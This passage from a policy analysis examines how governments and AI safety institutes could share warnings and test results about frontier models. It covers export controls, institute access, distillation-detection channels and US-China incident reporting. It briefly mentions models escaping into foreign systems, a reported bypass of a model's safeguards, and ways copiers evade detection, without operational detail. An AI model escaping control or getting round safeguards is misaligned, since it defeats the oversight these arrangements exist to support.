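The two governments would also have to agree on which events require a message. They could do this without accepting each other's safety frameworks or sharing test results. A simple rule would be to send a notice whenever a model from one country enters a system in the other without permission (level 2 on the illustrative incident scale), even if it has done no known harm. Waiting until level 4, when someone has died or critical infrastructure has failed, would miss the period when a warning could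 help most.

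## What holds states back from sharing

A government that warns a rival about an escaped agent gives away little, because the rival would probably find the agent anyway. Reporting that a new model can break into well-defended networks is riskier, because the rival learns something new about the sender's technology and perhaps about the sender's own weak points.

### Weaknesses and advantages

Suppose Alder's government tells twenty others that Alder's model can find unreported flaws in software that banks use. Banks in its own country would remain exposed until the software's makers fixed the flaws. If the information leaked, criminals would know where to look, and foreign spies would learn that Alder has a model worth stealing.

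A state may withhold information about software flaws because it wants to exploit them itself. Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A government that uses a model this way has a reason to hide what the model can do, even from allies whose banks run software with the same flaws.

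In February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration on AI governance that China signed (Katz, 2025, *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*). Britain refused partly on security grounds. A British spokesperson told reporters that the text did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to The Standard. The Paris Call avoids much of this problem by promising to publish only non-sensitive results.

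Secrecy about a capability may not protect anyone for long. Andrew Strait, a senior official at UK AISI, said that open-source models may be only five to seven months behind the leading ones (Figueiredo 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). If that gap is measured from a leading model's release, a foreign government that hears of a new hacking ability on release day has five to seven months before anyone can download a model that has it too. Hearing two months earlier would give it seven to nine months.

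The best available answer is a notice like the one Alder's government sent abroad in the earlier example, which gave the level reached but not the prompts or any unfixed flaw. Such a notice makes a leak less dangerous but still reveals how far the country's developers have got.

### What the institutes could tell one another

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes rules for what the British and American AI safety institutes should pass to the international network of institutes. They should share useful information by default unless it is a company's property or a leak could help someone build more capable models or endanger national security. If either concern clearly applies, they should keep the information from the network, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They would decide unclear cases one by one.

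| Information | Main benefit | Main risk | Thurnherr's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing and risk management; definitions of incidents | Governments find it easier to agree on what a result means | Low | Share by default |
| Testing software; lessons from running an institute | Newer institutes become useful sooner | Low | Share by default |
| Unfinished safety research | Institutes avoid repeating one another's work | It may contain ideas for making models more capable | Case by case |
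| Forecasts of risks and capabilities | Governments can prepare for the same dangers | Criminals may learn which models are worth breaking into | Case by case |
| Detailed test methods | More institutes can run the tests | Attackers could use them to bring out dangerous abilities | Case by case |
| Test results, after a model's release | Institutes agree more closely on what models can do | Companies may become less willing to cooperate | Case by case |
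| Test results or access to the model, before release | Institutes know sooner what is coming | Leaks to commercial competitors or rival states | Keep from the network |
| Reports of cyberattacks on AI companies | Institutes can prepare for misuse of a stolen model | Leaks would show thieves how to get in | Keep from the network, except perhaps in outline |
| Model weights and training secrets | Institutes could study the model directly | Rivals could copy it | Keep from the network |

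Thurnherr thinks sharing also benefits the state that shares. If institutes agree on methods, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Other governments may also be more willing to cooperate with a country that is open about the risks its companies create.

Thurnherr's scheme would hold back the information that matters most for early warning. In the earlier example, Alder's government told partner institutes on day 21 that an unreleased model had reached step 3 of the cyber chain. Under her default, the network would not receive this because it is a test result from before release. She accepts that her categories are too broad, and the one for pre-release test results could easily be split. A notice giving only the level and the test version would be of little use to a competitor, unlike the full test records.

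She is cautious largely because the institutes depend on companies, which can stop cooperating if an institute passes on too much. She expects this concern to weaken if institutes gain the power to demand information. A legal duty to report, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would therefore make international sharing easier as well.

### Export controls

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use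 of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The order made no exception for allies. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos only days before the order. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). The department lifted the order less than three weeks later, but by then some foreign governments doubted they could depend on the United States, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

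The order may also have discouraged companies from reporting flaws. Officials acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that researchers at Amazon had reportedly found. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). The government may have had evidence it did not publish. Even so, a company that finds a similar flaw in its own or a rival's model now knows that reporting it could lead officials to take the model off the market within days.

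Foreign testers can lose access to a model without a government order. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give UK AISI the model before launching it on 1 September, although it gave comparable American organisations access. This was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* also relies on the Financial Times. Anthropic has not explained its decision.

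Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more of this, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. But a single case is weak evidence of a policy, and at about the same time OpenAI let UK AISI test Astra before its public release. The Mythos 5.1 case still shows how much UK AISI's early work depends on goodwill. It also weakens the assumption in Thurnherr's paper that Britain has privileged access and must decide how much to pass on, since Britain was among the countries waiting to be told about the model.

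A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee could exempt named institutes from any future order if they met American security standards. The US government could still withdraw the guarantee, but it would be breaking a promise to an ally.

### Commercial secrets and unequal expertise

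Belfield argues that sharing commercially sensitive information with a government, rather than privately with selected rivals, should raise no competition-law concern. But foreign governments may want to favour their own companies. French leaders responded to the June order by calling for faster support for Mistral, and an American developer might reasonably wonder whether a confidential report sent to the French government would help a French competitor.

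The sender can limit this risk by leaving out training methods, as Alder did, and by requiring the recipient to ask before passing a report to anyone else. The recipient could also bar staff who read such reports from working for a domestic developer for a year or two. These rules are hard to enforce from abroad, so companies will probably accept them only for information whose leak would not seriously harm them.

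Expertise varies even more between states than commercial interest does. Many governments lack the technical understanding to police AI, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days later, and security experts around the world relied on them.

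A government without testers has trouble using any report it receives. If its officials were told that Alder's model succeeds at step 3 in 31 per cent of attempts with a debugging tool, they might not know whether hospitals need to do anything. Such a government also has few findings to offer in return and may be less able to keep a secret, so better-equipped governments have little reason to include it.

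UK AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, so a new institute can start testing open-weight models without first building its own tools. But Thurnherr warns that institutes can rely too much on one another. If every institute used the same software and questions, a single fault could mislead them all. A few institutes should therefore keep separate tests for the most dangerous levels. Governments with no testers need a different kind of notice, one that identifies the systems at risk and explains what their owners should do.

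### Definitions and foreign regulators

Differences in legal definitions are easier to overcome than they look if governments exchange facts about a model and let each recipient classify it. A European official would learn much more from a test score and the settings used than from hearing that a model is "covered" under the classified American threshold. Each government could then apply its own law without changing it. Allies want to keep their own laws, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes one representative as saying that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

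Exchanging facts does not, however, reduce the fear that a foreign regulator will use them. AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, and it also represents the EU in the network of institutes. A developer that gives CAISI a report might therefore worry that the report will reach the AI Office, which can punish the developer.

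Some information in a report could be useful in cases unrelated to safety. Belfield notes that a description of a model's training data might reveal copyrighted material and become evidence in a lawsuit. The American government shares the companies' suspicion. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised foreign governments for considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

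Governments could agree that a recipient may use a shared report to protect people but not as evidence against the company. The AI Office could still open its own investigation and demand the same facts directly. That seems fair, since an office that had read about a serious danger could hardly ignore it. But the agreement would not reassure companies much, because the office would still know from the report what to ask for. Governments could separate the two uses more firmly by sending reports to a technical unit whose staff could pass on urgent warnings but not the underlying documents.

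### A channel built to catch copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about Chinese companies that copy their models. The opening of the story is on Bloomberg Law (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026), and the rest is in Hindustan Times (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). Much of the story relies on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

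In the copying method, called distillation, a developer sends large numbers of questions to a strong model and trains a new one on the answers. This costs much less than building an equally good model from scratch. Companies often do this with their own models, but the dispute is about outsiders who do it without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities this way. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

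The American companies give commercial and safety reasons for acting together. According to an unnamed source, US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs the companies billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies also say that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, such as limits on help with deadly pathogens. That danger is plausible, but when Bloomberg's report appeared, the three companies had not shown how much of China's progress depended on copying.

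A channel like this is very hard to open to the companies its members are monitoring. The members share signs that someone is copying a model, such as unusual patterns of requests. If DeepSeek could read those messages, it would know which patterns to avoid. Copiers already have ways around direct detection. One is buying other people's conversations with a model, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as particularly hard to stop.

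The Forum also runs the agreement under which American developers share information about dangerous capabilities, so the dispute affects safety warnings too. Chinese companies have little reason to share information with a body that helps their rivals catch them copying, and the Forum's members have little wish to invite them. Yet any Chinese company that has copied a dangerous capability without its safeguards is among those that most need a warning about it.

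The Forum could use different staff and recipients for each of the two kinds of information, and offer outsiders only the safety notices. Flaws in models that anyone can download would be a good place to start. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers have begun to build products on Chinese open models, so a flaw in one of those models can endanger customers in both countries. A notice about such a flaw would not reveal how either side detects copying.

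### The American lead over China

After his September summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said of sharing with China, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said China wanted to stop American progress. At the same summit, he agreed to a channel for AI incidents. These positions are consistent because a message about an escaped agent doesn't help China build a better model.

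Chip controls make anything more ambitious difficult. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. Three days later, the two presidents met in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Global Times is state media, and such general promises are easy to make. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out that China's account of the meeting did not mention chips.

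The controls also give Chinese developers a reason to withhold information about what their models can do. If a company reported that its new model had dangerous capabilities, US officials could cite this as proof that China still had too many good chips. If it reported a weak result, its competitors would learn that it was behind. For now, the two governments can realistically exchange incident warnings and perhaps test results for models that are already public.

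### What a regime can do without the absent powers

BetaKit reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed the Paris Call. According to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the meeting's participant list also included no official EU representatives. The Call's founders therefore include neither the main AI powers nor the body with the strongest legal right to demand information from developers.

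The signatories can still agree on a report format, warn one another about incidents on their own territory, and test any model with published weights. Most Chinese models have published weights, so China's absence hinders this testing less than one might expect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed and can publish standard reports on their own models. Google and Meta remain subject to EU law when they offer their models in Europe, whether or not they sign.

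The signatories cannot guarantee access to an unreleased American model. A company's promise does not bind its government, and the June order showed that Washington can cut off foreign users overnight. If the US government discovered a dangerous ability through its classified tests, the Call would not oblige it to tell anyone. The signatories also have no way to learn about a Chinese model before its release.

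Chatham House calls global monitoring and information-sharing "a non-starter" without the United States and its AI companies. This is right for early warning about the most capable models, but too pessimistic about sharing information on methods and incidents. Chatham House itself recommends that other countries work around a US absence through regional cooperation and cooperation among middle powers.

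### Five partial arrangements

States that cannot agree on a full regime could adopt part of one.

| Arrangement | Obstacle it removes | Obstacle it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Share test methods but not results | Governments give away few secrets, and weaker institutes learn to test | Nobody learns what an unreleased model can do |
| Share only incidents | Rivals can warn each other without discussing their best models | The warning comes after something has gone wrong |
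| Bilateral channels | The sender can check one partner's security and set rules for using the report | Most countries are left out, and either government can end the arrangement |
| A trusted intermediary | Rivals and regulators do not see each other's details | Export controls still apply, and the intermediary attracts spies |
| Market access conditional on common tests | Companies cannot avoid the tests by declining to sign | The developer's government can forbid foreign testing |

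Sharing methods is the easiest way to start because the network already does it. It also makes later sharing more useful, since governments that have agreed on a test can understand each other's results. An incident channel suits the United States and China better because neither has to trust the other's tests.

Bilateral channels can carry more sensitive material, and the Trump administration prefers them to multilateral bodies. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* is a modest example, in which the two countries' institutes share expertise on testing. Britain's failure to win an exemption in June shows the weakness of relying on one powerful partner. Separate deals would also produce different rules for each pair of countries, unless they all used the same report.

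A trusted intermediary could help where two sides want to compare results but not exchange them. It might run the same test on an American and a Chinese model and tell each government only whether either model had reached step 4 of the cyber chain. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would include Google, which has not signed the Paris Call, but China is unlikely to trust a body founded by three American companies. A third country's institute would be more neutral, though both governments would have to let it examine their companies' models, and neither has shown any sign that it would.

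Market access is the only one of the five that would put real pressure on companies. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. These countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on an agenda before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

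The plan makes sense because few developers would want to lose so many customers. But the customers would lose access to the best models, and a threat to refuse those models is less convincing from countries that badly want them. European organisations spent part of 2026 trying to get access to Mythos. The United States might also retaliate with trade measures. And the condition wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, or one that people can download from a country outside the group.

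Export controls pose the most direct problem. If the US government forbade foreign testing of an American model, its developer could not meet the condition even if it wanted to. The middle powers could avoid this by accepting results from the developer's own national institute, as long as the institute used the common test and published a standard report. CAISI could then test American models in the United States, and no foreign official would need access before release. The middle powers would have to trust CAISI's work, but they could check it by repeating some of the tasks once the model was on sale.
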